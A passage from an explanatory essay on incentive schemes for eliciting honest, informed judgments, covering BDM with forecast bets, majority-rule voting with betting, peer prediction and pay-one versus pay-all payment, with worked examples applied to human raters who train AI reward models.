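Now add the bet, and suppose she expects everyone else to evaluate. In a large group, the average of their reports will equal the state. If she does not evaluate, her best forecast is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5 and costs her 0.25λ. If she does evaluate, her own value gives the state away, because −$1 and $1 occur only in state 0 and $0 and $2 only in state 1. She then forecasts perfectly. Evaluation is now worth

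0.21 + 0.25λ

which exceeds $10 once λ is above about 39. At those stakes, evaluating is the best reply to everyone else evaluating, and the average report equals the true average.

Economists had already used bets on other people's reports, mostly to make people honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses such schemes, known as peer prediction, as a way to pay people who label training data when nobody can check their answers directly. In *Simple bets to elicit private signals*, Baillon and Xu (2021) offer people bets on whether an item they know something about will be rated above or below a random item. Under certain conditions, the bet people choose reveals what they know, even if the ratings are biased.

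BDM-with-betting relies on BDM to make people honest and uses the bet only to give them a reason to learn. This is hard to apply to people who rate AI answers, because they don't normally buy the answers they judge. A developer would have to offer them something they want, such as a finished answer to a question of their own. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, avoid this problem by paying a rater more when their ranking puts pairs of items in the same order as another rater's. They prove that this rewards honest rankings and test it on simulated data and a dataset of sushi preferences. But it may also reward skimming, because raters who all skim a polished answer will agree that it is good.

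### Two equilibria

In the upgrade example, whether she evaluates depends on what she expects the others to do. Suppose she thinks nobody else will evaluate. The others will then all report 50 cents in either state, so she can forecast the average perfectly without evaluating. Evaluation is again worth only 21 cents to her, however large λ is. So there is also an equilibrium in which nobody evaluates and the researcher's estimate is always off by 50 cents. The error is the same in the ex ante benchmark, so the bet doesn't make the estimate worse.

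Participants might well end up in the uninformed equilibrium. They forecast perfectly in both equilibria, so they earn the same bonus, but in the uninformed one each saves the $10 cost of evaluation and forgoes only the 21 cents they would gain from better purchases. If raters can talk to each other, as they often do in online forums, they have a strong incentive to agree not to evaluate.

Higher stakes make it harder to sustain an outcome in which nobody evaluates. If a share q of the other raters evaluate, the average report differs by q between the two states, and the bet adds 0.25λq² to the value of evaluating. At λ = 400, a rater will evaluate if she expects at least 31% of the others to do so. At λ = 10,000, the threshold is only about 6%. A developer could try to raise raters' expectations above the threshold by hiring a small group of experts, watching them work and telling everyone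 else that the experts' reports will count towards the average.

A little free information can also remove the uninformed equilibrium. Suppose everyone learns at no cost whether her value is at least $0. A person who hears "no" knows that her value is −$1. A person who hears "yes" is equally likely to have a value of $0, $1 or $2, so she states $1. (Camara and colleagues print these reports as 2/3 and −2, which does not fit their definitions.) In state 0, half the people state −$1 and half state $1, for an average of 0. In state 1, everyone states $1. The average report now equals the state even if nobody learns more about her value.

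The average also stays the same if some people do evaluate, because their true values have the same average as the reports they would otherwise have made. So a person no longer needs to guess how hard the others are working. If she hears "yes", state 1 has a probability of 2/3, the variance of her forecast is 2/9 and evaluation is worth

1/9 + 2λ/9

She will pay $10 for it whenever λ is above 44.5, whatever the others do. If λ is below 44.5, she won't, but the researcher still gets the right average.

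Hints and experts don't always help. Suppose 30% of raters can evaluate without effort, but their values depend only on personal taste. The other 70% all have the same value, which depends on the state, but evaluating takes them a lot of effort. The first group's average report is the same in either state, so learning the state does not help anyone predict it. Each member of the second group has a reason to evaluate only if others in that group do, so the uninformed equilibrium remains. This could easily happen if a developer hired fluent writers to judge style and hoped that their presence would make other raters check the facts.

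Camara and colleagues prove that no payment scheme solves this problem in general. A researcher who wants to learn a statistic exactly, in every equilibrium and for every population the model allows, can recover only statistics that never vary and so don't need to be measured. The result holds even if some people in every population are informed from the start. It does not rule out schemes that work for particular populations or that give only a range.

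### Why reporting errors stop moving together

BDM-with-betting does meet a weaker standard. As the number of participants and the stakes grow together, it has equilibria in which the average report converges to the true average value. In every other equilibrium, the estimate is, in the limit, at least as good as the ex ante benchmark. This result is Theorem 1 in one version of the paper and part of Theorem 2 in another, where Theorem 1 is the impossibility result.

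The bet pays a rater for predicting others, so she may never learn her own value. The researcher doesn't need her to learn it, as long as raters' reporting errors are unrelated and so cancel out in the average.

To see why the bet has this effect, suppose a person tends to overstate her value when other people's reports are high. Knowing her error would then help her forecast the average report. She can find her error by evaluating fully and comparing the result with what she would otherwise have reported. When λ is large, the better forecast is worth the effort of evaluating, so she evaluates and her error disappears. In equilibrium, then, people's errors can be only weakly related to the average report.

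Camara and colleagues put a number on how weak. Let C be the covariance between her error and the average report, R the distance between the lowest and highest possible values, and c̄ the most that a thorough evaluation could cost. They show that such an evaluation raises her expected bonus by at least λC²/R³. In equilibrium that gain can't exceed the cost, so

|C| ≤ √(R³c̄/λ)

and the researcher has to quadruple the stakes to halve the bound.

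This holds in every equilibrium, including the uninformed one, where the average report never changes and so can't be related to anything. To show that the estimate is right, Camara and colleagues also need an equilibrium in which errors are unrelated to the true average value. The average error is the difference between the average report and the average value, so if each person's error is unrelated to both, it is also unrelated to the average error. Since the average error is the average of these individual errors, it must then be close to zero.

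To find such an equilibrium, they first imagine a world in which people can make only the inquiries that best predict the true average value. Errors in that world can't be related to the true average, because if they were, learning one's error would improve the prediction. The average report is therefore accurate. They then bring back the other inquiries and show that, with enough participants and high enough stakes, nobody wants to use them. This is because the others' reports now track the true average, so the inquiries that best predict it are also the best ones for winning the bet.

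The polished answer shows why an indirect proof is useful. Suppose full evaluation costs $1 and raters face the bet as well as BDM. If nobody evaluates, the average is 67 or 33 cents depending on whether the answer is polished, and evaluating helps a rater work out which. If she liked the answer at first but then finds it useless, she knows it must be polished. But if everyone evaluates, the average is always 50 cents, so there is nothing left to predict and nobody has a reason to evaluate. When the stakes are high, neither situation is an equilibrium.

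The equilibrium lies in between, with some of the raters who liked the answer evaluating it and the rest relying on their first impression. If a share s of them skip the evaluation, the average differs by s/3 between polished and plain answers. For a rater who liked the answer, evaluation reduces the variance of polish, counted as 1 or 0, from 2/9 to 1/6 on average. That makes the bet worth λs²/162 to her, on top of the 11 cents from BDM. She is indifferent when the total equals $1, which gives

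s = 12/√λ

At λ = 14,400, 10% of raters skip the evaluation, and the average is 51.7 cents for a polished answer and 48.3 cents for a plain one. At λ = 1.44 million, 1% skip it, and the average is within a fifth of a cent of the true value. Standard BDM was off by 17 cents.

The theory also covers participants who find a cheaper way to win. Suppose a $2 review reveals the state in the upgrade example but not how well the upgrade suits a particular person. Participants can then read the review, forecast perfectly and state the average value for that state. Each report is a dollar off the participant's own value, but half are too high and half too low, so the average is right. This partly answers the worry that raters would study their colleagues instead of the question, and the shortcut may not matter to a researcher who wants only the average. But neither a researcher nor a developer training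 a model can treat an individual report as that rater's considered preference.

### What the average hides

By Theorem 2, the researcher can learn only the average valuation. More exactly, he can recover the average of σ(v) across the population only if σ is a straight-line function, such as one that converts dollars into euros or subtracts a fixed fee. OpenAI could therefore learn what GPT-5 would be worth to people on average, but not how many would buy it at a given price. To find the share who would pay at least $20, for example, it would need a σ that jumps from 0 to 1 at $20, which is not a straight line.

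Suppose half of a population would turn out to value an option at α and the other half at −α, with no hidden state linking their values. Suppose also that full evaluation takes effort worth much more than α to each person. BDM then gives nobody enough reason to evaluate. Neither does the bet, since learning her own value wouldn't help a rater predict what others will report. Everyone therefore states 0, as they would if they were all truly indifferent. The average is right in both cases, but the researcher can't tell a population split between strong likes and strong dislikes from one that doesn't care.

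Higher stakes don't help, because everyone already forecasts 0 perfectly. A different scheme doesn't help either. Suppose a person would evaluate an option, then send one message if she likes it and another if she dislikes it. She could instead skip the evaluation and always send the first message. Her two possible values differ by 2α, and Camara and colleagues show that skipping loses her at most twice that difference, or 4α. If the effort of evaluating is worth more than 4α to her, she will skip it under any scheme. Her expected value is then 0, and she behaves exactly like someone who is indifferent.

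The researcher might hope to learn from the people who already know what they want. If only uninformed people state 0, he could discard the zeros and look at the rest. But some zeros may be sincere. Take α = $10 and compare two populations:

| Population | Who states −$10, $0 and $10 | Share who would pay $5 if informed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a strong view, but 60% can't afford to find out which | 20%, 60%, 20% | 50% |
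| 60% are truly indifferent, and the rest know their strong views | 20%, 60%, 20% | 20% |

The reports are identical, so discarding the zeros gives the right answer for the first population and the wrong one for the second.

The researcher could also ask all participants for α directly and fine everyone if their answers differ. In the model, participants know how values are spread even if they don't know their own. Everyone answering $10 would be an equilibrium, but so would everyone answering $0 or $1,000. If participants all gave the same false answer, the researcher could end up worse off than with the ex ante guess, so this scheme fails the test that BDM-with-betting passes.

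This is a serious limit for AI training, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts the share of raters who choose an answer into a reward gap, and bets can't recover that share. The average valuation can even favour the answer that fewer people would choose. If 80% of people would value answer A over answer B by $1 after full evaluation, and 20% would value B over A by $10, B is worth $1.20 more on average. A reward model fitted to the informed choices would favour A by a reward gap of about 1.4.

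The better target depends on why the developer asked. The average reflects how much people care, which may be what a company wants when it decides which of two features to build. It also gives more weight to people who can afford to state large amounts. If raters act as a legislature, as in Coyne's authority account, each rater would normally get one vote.

### What the guarantee demands

In the theorem, λ can grow without limit. Researchers can't calculate in advance how large it needs to be, because they don't know what evaluation costs or how values are linked. A λ of 39 was enough in the upgrade example. But under the general bound, keeping the covariance below 0.1 for every possible population takes a λ of 27,000 if values are spread over $3 and evaluation costs $10. A forecast that was off by 50 cents would then cost a rater $6,750.

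Few raters would accept a job in which they could owe that much. Camara and colleagues add a fixed amount to the bonus, enough to cover the largest possible loss, so that nobody owes money. In the upgrade example, with λ at 40 and forecasts and averages between 0 and 1, that amount would be $40 per person. Anyone who forecasts perfectly gets the full $40 in both the informed and uninformed equilibria.

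The estimate also needs many people. In the upgrade example, informed values differ from the average by $1, so the average of 25 informed reports is typically off by 20 cents, and the average of 2,500 by 2 cents. At $40 each, 25 people cost $1,000. At $1,000 per pair, a dataset the size of the one Wu used to train reward models, about 160,000 pairs, would cost $160 million. These costs fall quickly if evaluation is cheaper. If it costs $1 instead of $10, a λ of about 3 is enough. Even so, bets look better suited to a few important questions than to routine labelling.

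The assumption that people care only about expected money is also less plausible when stakes are large. A risk-averse rater may accept a lower expected bonus in exchange for a safer forecast, and it is unclear how much of the incentive to learn would remain. Chen and colleagues designed their agreement payments to reward honest ranking even when raters are risk-averse, but they don't address whether raters would make the effort to evaluate.

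The most doubtful assumption is that participants share a correct understanding of the odds, known as a common prior. Camara and colleagues suggest relaxing it in future work, and related schemes can sometimes do without it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, lets the experts who judge the answers start from different priors, provided these are drawn independently from the same distribution. With enough experts and participants, honesty is then close to an equilibrium. But this result only concerns honest reporting, so it doesn't rule out the uninformed equilibrium in the upgrade example, where participants already report honestly.

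The assumption of a common prior allows for people who are ignorant but not for people who are confidently wrong, like the pasta rater who misunderstands the physics. She expects a cookery reference to confirm her theory and any colleague who looks it up to agree with her. She therefore thinks that looking it up would not improve her forecast, so no bet is large enough to make her do it.

A bet could work if the rater had some doubt, but the more confident she was, the larger it would have to be. The variance of her belief is 0.25 if she thinks two states equally likely, 0.09 if she is 90% confident in one of them, and about 0.01 if she is 99% confident. Getting her to evaluate as much as an undecided rater would therefore takes nearly three times the stakes at 90% confidence and about 25 times at 99%. This makes the mistakes that raters are surest about the most expensive to correct, and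 they may also be the ones that most raters share.

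## Theory: adding bets to a vote between two answers

Raters of AI output rarely state a value in dollars. They pick one of two answers, which is closer to voting. Camara and colleagues also study voting, but their voters are a committee that chooses one option for everybody. The committee's members come at random from a larger population, as in a citizens' assembly, and the result affects them. The researcher wants the option with the higher average value for that population.

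### Why voters stay uninformed

Suppose 101 people vote on which of two answers, A or B, to post on a help page they all use. Having A instead of B is worth either $1 or −$1 to each person, which she can learn only by full evaluation. In the population they come from, considered support for A is equally likely to be 70% or 30%.

Under majority rule, one person's vote matters only if the other 100 split evenly. If the others all evaluate, that happens about once in 77,000 votes. When it does, knowing her own value would gain her 50 cents on average, so evaluating is worth less than a thousandth of a cent to her overall.

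Even a voter who knew she had the deciding vote might spend too little on evaluating the answers. If A is either good for all 101 people or bad for all of them, learning whether it is good or bad is worth $50.50 to the group but only 50 cents to her, so she won't spend more than 50 cents to find out.

Majority rule can also give an uninformed person a reason to vote against her own best guess. Suppose three people vote on the two pasta answers and will cook from the winner. The first has looked up the physics and will vote for whichever answer is right. The second loves the sauce and always votes for A. The third wants the right answer to win but hasn't checked, and thinks A is 60% likely to be right. If A is right, the other two vote for it and her vote changes nothing. If B is right, they split and her vote decides the winner. So she should vote for B, even though she thinks A is probably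 right.

Economists call a vote pivotal if changing it would change the result, and the third voter reasons as if hers were pivotal. Her reasoning does no harm here, because the right answer always wins. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) describes a model by Feddersen and Pesendorfer in which a large electorate that reasons this way almost always picks the right option, while honest voters might not. But each voter has to solve for thresholds that involve a complicated integral and expect everyone else to do the same. Camara and colleagues cite an example with a worse outcome, in which the group would do better to choose without a vote. Whether or not the group chooses well, the votes no longer show what each voter thinks, which is what a developer collects them to learn.

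### Adding a bet on the result

Camara and colleagues' remedy is majority-rule-with-betting. Each voter forecasts what share of the other voters will pick A, and then votes. With probability 1 − δ, the option with more votes wins. With the small probability δ, the researcher draws one voter at random, and that voter's choice wins. Every voter also earns a bonus equal to λ times her forecast's score under a proper scoring rule.

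Each voter has some chance of deciding alone, so every vote could matter. Without that chance, a voter who was sure that everyone else would pick A would have to reason about a tie that could not happen. The scheme pays only for forecasts, so nobody can buy votes, and a good forecaster's vote counts no more than anyone else's. Voters might refuse to bet against each other, because anyone willing to take the other side may know something they don't. They would then have little reason to learn, so the researcher funds the bonuses.

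Theorem 3 extends the earlier theorem's two guarantees from average valuations to votes. As the committee and the stakes grow, there is an equilibrium in which the better option wins. In every equilibrium, including those where nobody evaluates, the result is at least as good as choosing the option that looked better at the start.

The general proof of the theorem uses a more complicated scheme. Voters state dollar values, the option with the higher total usually wins, and a voter whose report changes the result pays for the others' net loss. Camara and colleagues concede that this is vote buying and would be unacceptable in many settings. The simple majority version needs two special assumptions.

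The first assumption is that every value is either 1 or −1. Without it, majority rule can choose badly when a few people care a great deal, because it ignores how much people care. The second assumption is that a voter learns either her exact value or nothing. Otherwise, a majority leaning slightly towards an option could outvote a minority who knew that it would hurt them.

If all values are 1 or −1, the average value is twice the share of supporters minus one. Learning the average therefore reveals the share, which bets on valuations can't recover in general. But the vote tally may still be a poor measure of considered support. Suppose everyone knows that considered support for A is 60%. A is then the best guess and nobody has anything left to learn about the share, so in equilibrium everyone can skip the evaluation and vote for A. The right option wins, but by 100% to 0%. A reward model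 fitted to those votes would keep widening the gap between the two answers' rewards, when the correct gap is about 0.41.

### Why the bet restores honest voting

Reasoning about a tie changes a person's vote only if she could learn something about her own value from a tie. In that case, learning her own value would also help her predict the vote, so she evaluates if the stakes are high enough. She then has nothing more to learn from a tie about what she wants, and she votes for the option she prefers. If her value is unrelated to how others vote, she learns nothing from a tie and votes for her best guess.

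In the pasta vote, the other two voters both choose A if A is right, and only one of them does if B is right. The third voter therefore expects A's share of their votes to be 100% with probability 0.6 and 50% with probability 0.4, a distribution with variance 0.06. Looking up the physics would let her forecast the share perfectly, so under the quadratic score the lookup is worth 0.06λ to her. If she values the time it takes at 50 cents, she will do it when λ is above about $8, and then vote for the right answer because she knows it is right.

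The general proof needs far higher stakes. Camara and colleagues bound the chance that thinking about being pivotal will change a voter's expected value by more than a given amount. With 101 voters, values of ±$1, a δ of 1% and evaluations that cost up to $1, the bound requires a λ of about $16 trillion to guarantee that a given voter's expected value has at most a 5% chance of changing by more than 10 cents. For the guarantee to cover all the voters at once, the stakes must rise 16-fold each time the committee doubles in size. As with valuations, the figure is so high because the bound has to hold for every population the model allows.

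### What the bet would cost

In the help-page example, a voter who has not evaluated forecasts 50%. She is always off by 20 points, apart from the luck of the draw, so the variance of the share is 0.04. Now suppose everyone else evaluates. If she evaluates too and finds that she prefers A, the chance that support is 70% rises from 50% to 70%. Her best forecast becomes 58%, and the variance falls to

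0.4² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0336

The same holds, with the numbers reversed, if she prefers B. Evaluation therefore raises her expected bonus by only 0.0064λ. If evaluation costs her $1, λ has to be above about $156 for the gain to exceed the cost.

Her own view is weak evidence about everyone else's, and it gets weaker as the vote gets closer. If support is 50% plus or minus d, with equal chance, evaluation reduces the variance by 4d⁴:

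| Considered support for A | Variance before evaluating | Variance after evaluating | λ needed for a $1 evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10% | 0.16 | 0.0576 | $10 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.04 | 0.0336 | $156 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.01 | 0.0096 | $2,500 |
| 55% or 45% | 0.0025 | 0.002475 | $40,000 |

This is awkward for training reward models, because errors on close pairs did the most damage in Wu's tests. These stakes also apply only if everyone else evaluates. If only half do, and the rest vote independently of the true level of support, the 70-or-30 case requires a λ of $625.

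The researcher would have to pay far less than λ. If λ is $156, a fixed bonus of $12.25 covers the largest loss that a rater who evaluates and forecasts sensibly would face in a large group. That rater would earn $7 on average, but one who skipped the evaluation and forecast 50% would earn $6, so only $1 of the $7 rewards evaluation.

The bet also rewards shortcuts. If a voter could find out directly whether support was 70% or 30%, perhaps from an earlier survey, her expected bonus would rise by $6.25 instead of $1. If everyone learned this way that support was 70%, they could all vote for A without knowing their own preferences. A would rightly win, but the tally wouldn't show the level of support. The simple version of the theorem assumes that no such shortcut exists.

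### Raters who don't care which answer wins

Committee members are affected by the result of their vote, but a paid rater may never use the model she helps to train. The case for extending the scheme to such raters is theoretical and lacks experimental evidence.

Suppose a rater gains nothing from either answer winning. Her bonus depends on her forecast of other people's votes, so her own vote doesn't affect it. She is free to vote honestly, at random or for the longer answer. The chance that her vote alone will decide the result gives her no reason to vote honestly, because the result doesn't matter to her.

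The scheme might still work if raters prefer to be honest when they lose nothing by it. If a rater expects her colleagues to evaluate the answers, a large enough bet gives her a reason to evaluate them too. Once she has, she may as well vote for the one she prefers.

But if raters expect their colleagues to follow some habit, the bet rewards them for predicting it. Suppose everyone knows that considered support for A is only 30%, but A is longer and raters habitually click on the longer answer. They can all forecast 100% for A, collect the full bonus and make A win. Uninformed committee members would vote for B, because they know the odds and care about the result. The theorem's guarantee that the outcome is at least as good as the best initial guess relies on this behavior, so it doesn't hold for raters who have no stake in the result.

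Raters can profit just as much from predicting shared mistakes. A rater who knows how many of her colleagues misunderstand boiling can earn the full bonus without checking the physics.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that unmonitored raters will drift towards answering at random to save effort. To give them a stake, a developer could again offer them answers to their own questions. With a small probability, a rater would receive only the answer she picked. This would give her a reason to vote for the one she prefers, but the bet would still have to provide most of the incentive to read the answers.

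People with a stake in the model may have other reasons to misreport. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups that share one model, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports how much it values every possible answer, and the developer trains the model to maximise the total, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If a group places some value on every answer but likes some more than others, it can always gain by misreporting, for instance by understating the value of the answer it likes least. They prevent this by charging groups for their influence on the result. Raters can't exaggerate in this way when they cast a single vote between two answers, but they could if they reported the strength of their preference on a scale.

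### Paying raters to match each other

Peer prediction makes the rater's own answer affect her pay, so it can reward honesty even if she has no stake in the result. In the original method (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), the developer uses each rater's answer to forecast the answer of a randomly chosen peer, then pays the rater for the forecast's accuracy under a proper scoring rule.

In the 70-or-30 example, someone who prefers A should expect a peer to prefer A with probability 58%. Someone who prefers B should expect it with probability 42%. When a rater reports A, the developer therefore enters a forecast of 58% for her, and when she reports B, 42%. If her peers evaluate and report honestly, the quadratic score gives her the following expected points:

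- 0.756 if she evaluates and reports honestly
- 0.744 if she reports without evaluating
- 0.731 if she evaluates and reports the opposite

At a λ of $78 a point, evaluating honestly earns her $1 more than not evaluating, and lying after evaluating loses her $2. This λ is half of what the bet on the vote share requires, because a rater who hasn't evaluated can no longer give a safe forecast of 50%.

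The method has serious drawbacks. The developer has to know the 58% and 42% in advance. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) adds that a rater's view must help predict her peer's. If readers of two poems divide purely by taste, and everyone knows the odds, the method gives them no reason to be honest. Honest reporting is also only one of several equilibria, and others may pay better. If all raters in the example report A without reading, each earns 0.824 points. This pays $5.25 more than honest work and also saves each rater the $1 cost of evaluation.

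In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment for pairwise comparisons that removes the reward for such blind agreement. Suppose one rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first rater prefers A to B, then C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. She therefore earns a bonus if the second rater also picks the first item in the pair, C, and pays a penalty if the third rater does. If everyone always picks the first item, both other raters pick C, so the bonus and the penalty cancel out.

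Under this payment, honesty is provably an equilibrium. It pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, except the one in which they all reverse every answer, which pays the same. In a test on 249 people's rankings of sushi, more than 75% would have earned positive pay with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random.

The proof assumes that raters are alike before they see the items, which may fail for polarising topics. It leaves out the effort that rating takes and the possibility that raters all answer a question other than the one asked. Suppose raters agree on which answers are better, but each gets a comparison wrong 20% of the time. If a bonus and a penalty are worth two points each, raters earn an average of 0.24 points per comparison by rating honestly, but 0.67 if they all rank the answers by length and never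 make a mistake. Camara and colleagues likewise note that peer prediction can fail when people have several ways to learn.

Chen and colleagues' more recent agreement payment, which rewards whole rankings, has the same weakness. They suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each rater so that raters can't coordinate on a fixed order. Shuffling alone would stop raters from coordinating on the left-hand answer, but not on the longer one. Rephrasing could equalise the lengths, but raters would then be judging different texts from those the model produced.

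Most of these guarantees also assume that raters want the highest expected score. A rater who will lose her job if she scores below some cut-off may prefer a safer strategy. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, require honesty to give a rater the best chance of reaching any cut-off. They found that no earlier peer prediction scheme naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and designed one that does when each rater has only two possible observations. Chen and colleagues' payment for rankings also meets the standard under its own assumptions.

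*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, a 2025 paper by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, proposes Acyclic Peer Agreement, a scheme for raters of AI answers that accounts for both effort and honesty. Manyika and colleagues say only that they "hope to prove" the scheme has three desirable properties: uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility and effort competitiveness. The first would be especially valuable, since Camara and colleagues know of no peer prediction scheme without dishonest equilibria.

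### Looking for surprising answers

Schemes that reward agreement can pressure minorities to hide their views. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, instead rewards answers that turn out more common than people predicted. Each person gives her own answer and forecasts everyone else's. In the 70-or-30 example, someone who prefers A expects 58% of people to agree with her, but expects the average forecast for A to be only about 51%. She therefore expects A to be surprisingly common, which gives her a reason to report that she prefers it. Unlike the original peer prediction method, the serum doesn't require the developer to know the odds. But Camara and colleagues point out that it doesn't necessarily give people a reason to learn more before they answer.

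Prelec and colleagues later used the same idea to choose between answers, without relying on payments. Their "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which can correct a shared mistake. Suppose 60% of raters choose A, the wrong pasta answer, and forecast that 95% will agree with them. The other 40% know the physics and that the mistake is common, so they forecast that 60% will choose A. The average forecast for A is 81%, but only 60% choose it, so B gets more votes than predicted and the method picks B.

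This depends on the better-informed raters knowing how common the mistake is. Suppose those raters expect only 20% of their colleagues to choose A, and the raters who choose A forecast 70%. The average forecast is then 50%, and the method wrongly picks A. The method also assumes that people report honestly, even if they want a particular answer to win.

Schoenebeck and Tao adapt the method for voters who do care about the result. Their running example is a university department deciding whether to hire someone. Each voter says whether she definitely wants to hire the candidate, definitely wants to reject them, or became more or less inclined to hire after the interview. The undecided voters also forecast what share of voters will say they definitely want to hire or became more inclined to hire. The mechanism enters a forecast of 0% for definite supporters and 100% for definite opponents.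 Unless either group is a majority, the department hires the candidate if the actual share is above the median forecast.

The same procedure could be used for the pasta answers. Suppose 20% of voters love the sauce and always want A, while the other 80% want whichever answer is right. Each answer is equally likely to be right. If A is right, 90% of the second group lean towards A, and if B is right, 60% still do. When B is right, 68% of all voters favour A, so a simple majority vote wrongly picks A. But the median forecast is about 73%, so the mechanism correctly picks B. When A is right, 92% favour it, the median forecast is about 82%, and the mechanism picks A.

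The sauce-lovers can't improve their chances by lying, because the mechanism already gives them the most favourable vote and forecast. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that if everyone is honest, the chance of choosing against the majority's informed wishes shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. No group of voters can gain more than a tiny amount by lying together. These results assume that everyone knows what share of voters are definite supporters, definite opponents or undecided. Schoenebeck and Tao show that the guarantees can't hold in general without this knowledge.

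The mechanism uses no money, so it guarantees honesty only if voters care who wins. It combines the impressions voters already have and doesn't reward them for looking more closely. Paid raters would therefore have no reason to read the answers, although they would also have no reason to manipulate the mechanism.

Asking raters to explain their answers could also expose a shared mistake. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models experts who have no stake in the outcome and whose knowledge overlaps. They report their beliefs in turn to a supervisor, and each earns more if her report improves the supervisor's forecast. If forty raters are 90% sure of A because of the same rule about boiling, a supervisor who sees only their beliefs may count that rule forty times. With explanations, the supervisor could see that they all relied on one rule, and check it. But writing explanations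 takes effort, so the supervisor has to commit to ignoring reports that come without one. Scoring forecasts in the basic scheme also requires eventually finding out the true answer, which is possible for cooking times but much harder for a choice between two poems.

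## When one choice changes the worth of another

Suppose a researcher offers a rater a choice between a left shoe and $5, and then a separate choice between the matching right shoe and $5. A single shoe is worth nothing to the rater, but the pair is worth $60. If the researcher honours both answers, the rater takes both shoes. Someone who read each answer separately would wrongly conclude that the rater values each shoe on its own at more than $5.

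Complementarity means that the worth of one chosen option depends on which other options or payments come with it. Suppose a rater chooses between a left shoe and $5, then between the matching right shoe and $5, and values the pair at more than $10. If the researcher honours both decisions (pay-all), the rater can choose both shoes and get the pair, so the answers can reflect complementarity. If the researcher draws one decision at random and honours only that one (pay-one), the rater can never get the pair and so takes the $5 both times. Those answers are right about each shoe alone, but adding them up would wrongly suggest that the pair is worth less than $10 to her. A shoe shop would learn more from the pay-all answers because it sells shoes in pairs.

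A rater who earns a flat fee and never receives the answers she picks has no rewards to combine. Complementarity arises when a developer adds bets, because the rater then holds several payments at once, and some may depend on a result she cares about. Complementarity can also arise in the AI answers themselves, whatever the developer pays.

### Two conditions for honest answers

Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, worked out when each scheme is incentive compatible, meaning that people pick their true favourite in every decision. Pay-all needs a condition called "no complementarities at the top". It requires that a person prefer the bundle of her favourites, each judged alone, to every other bundle she could build by taking one option from each decision. The shoe example violates this condition because her favourites are $5 and $5, but she would rather have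 two shoes than $10.

Pay-one needs monotonicity instead. Suppose the researcher rolls a k-sided die to choose which decision counts. Monotonicity means that the rater prefers one set of answers to another if it gives her something at least as good on every roll and something better on at least one. Honest answers give her a favourite on every roll. Lying gives her something worse on some rolls and nothing better on the rest, so she has no reason to lie, even in the shoe example.

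Monotonicity fails for people who care about the draw itself. Suppose an aunt has one concert ticket to give to one of two nieces, and slightly prefers to give it to the elder. If a researcher asked her once who should get it, she would name the elder. If the researcher asks twice and tells her that only one answer, picked at random, will count, she names each niece once so that both have a 50% chance. Naming the elder both times would have given her the result she prefers whichever answer was picked. Pay-all would do no better here, because with two tickets she would give one to each niece.

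Gambles can cause a less obvious failure. Someone might prefer a sure $5 to an 80% chance of $7, but prefer a 20% chance of $7 to a 25% chance of $5. Suppose the first choice is one of four, and only one, picked at random, will count. Taking the sure $5 then gives her a 25% chance of $5, and taking the gamble gives her a 20% chance of $7. If she multiplies the odds through like this, she will choose the gamble, although she would take the $5 if it were the only question. In slides with the same title, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2014) point out that only people who maximise expected utility can both multiply through and satisfy monotonicity. They also think most evidence is against people multiplying through.

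If a researcher assumes only monotonicity, pay-one is essentially the only incentive compatible scheme. If the researcher instead assumes only no complementarities at the top, pay-all is essentially the only one. When neither condition holds, Azrieli and colleagues know of no scheme that works for several decisions, so the remaining option is to ask each person a single question. Of the 59 experiments from 2011 that Azrieli and colleagues counted in leading journals, 25 had only one task, 20 paid for every task and 8 paid for one task drawn at random.

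BDM-with-betting is a pay-all scheme, since each participant gets both the result of the BDM stage and the bonus for her forecast. It meets the condition because Camara and colleagues assume that she adds the worth of the product to the money, so a bonus dollar is worth the same to her whether or not she gets the product.

### What tests of the two schemes found

A payment scheme is easiest to test when the researcher already knows the honest answer. In *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024) gave people a card worth either $1 or $3 and used BDM to buy it back, so the best offer was always the card's stated worth. They paid some people for one randomly drawn round and others for every round. They also varied the chance that a person would be paid at all, from 100% down to 0.2%, and told one group that the money was hypothetical.

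None of this detectably changed the gap between people's offers and the card's worth, which averaged 52%. The offers were more accurate when the card was worth more and less accurate when the random prices covered a wider range.

This is only mildly reassuring. A dollar card doesn't become more valuable when it comes with another dollar card, so pay-all could introduce little complementarity. People also had nothing to learn about the card, because its value was printed on it. And if it made no difference whether the money was real or hypothetical, it was unlikely to matter which of two ways real money was paid.

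A third experiment, on gambles, did find an effect. Drichoutis and colleagues had 610 people choose between gambles such as a 25% chance of $1.50 and a 20% chance of $2.50. In the two pairs of this kind, people took the safer gamble 23.5% of the time when only one choice counted for payment. When every choice counted, with the amounts scaled down to keep total pay similar, they took it 36% of the time if a single draw settled all the gambles and 33% if each gamble had its own draw, though the increase to 33% was only borderline significant. Pairs in which one option was certain showed no clear difference. The researchers suggest that several gambles together felt more like a certain income, which made people more cautious.

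Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, tested pay-one more directly by comparing it with a question that decided a person's pay on its own. They recruited 1,003 people online, who first made 24 choices, knowing there was a 50% chance that one of these choices would count. Everyone then learned whether the first or second part of the study would pay, and answered one last question. They weren't told that it repeated one from the first part. For about half of them, this last answer determined all their earnings beyond the fixed fee.

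| Answer | Share giving it under pay-one | Share giving it when only this question paid |
|---|---|---|
| A sure $5 over an 80% chance of $7 | 82% | 84% |
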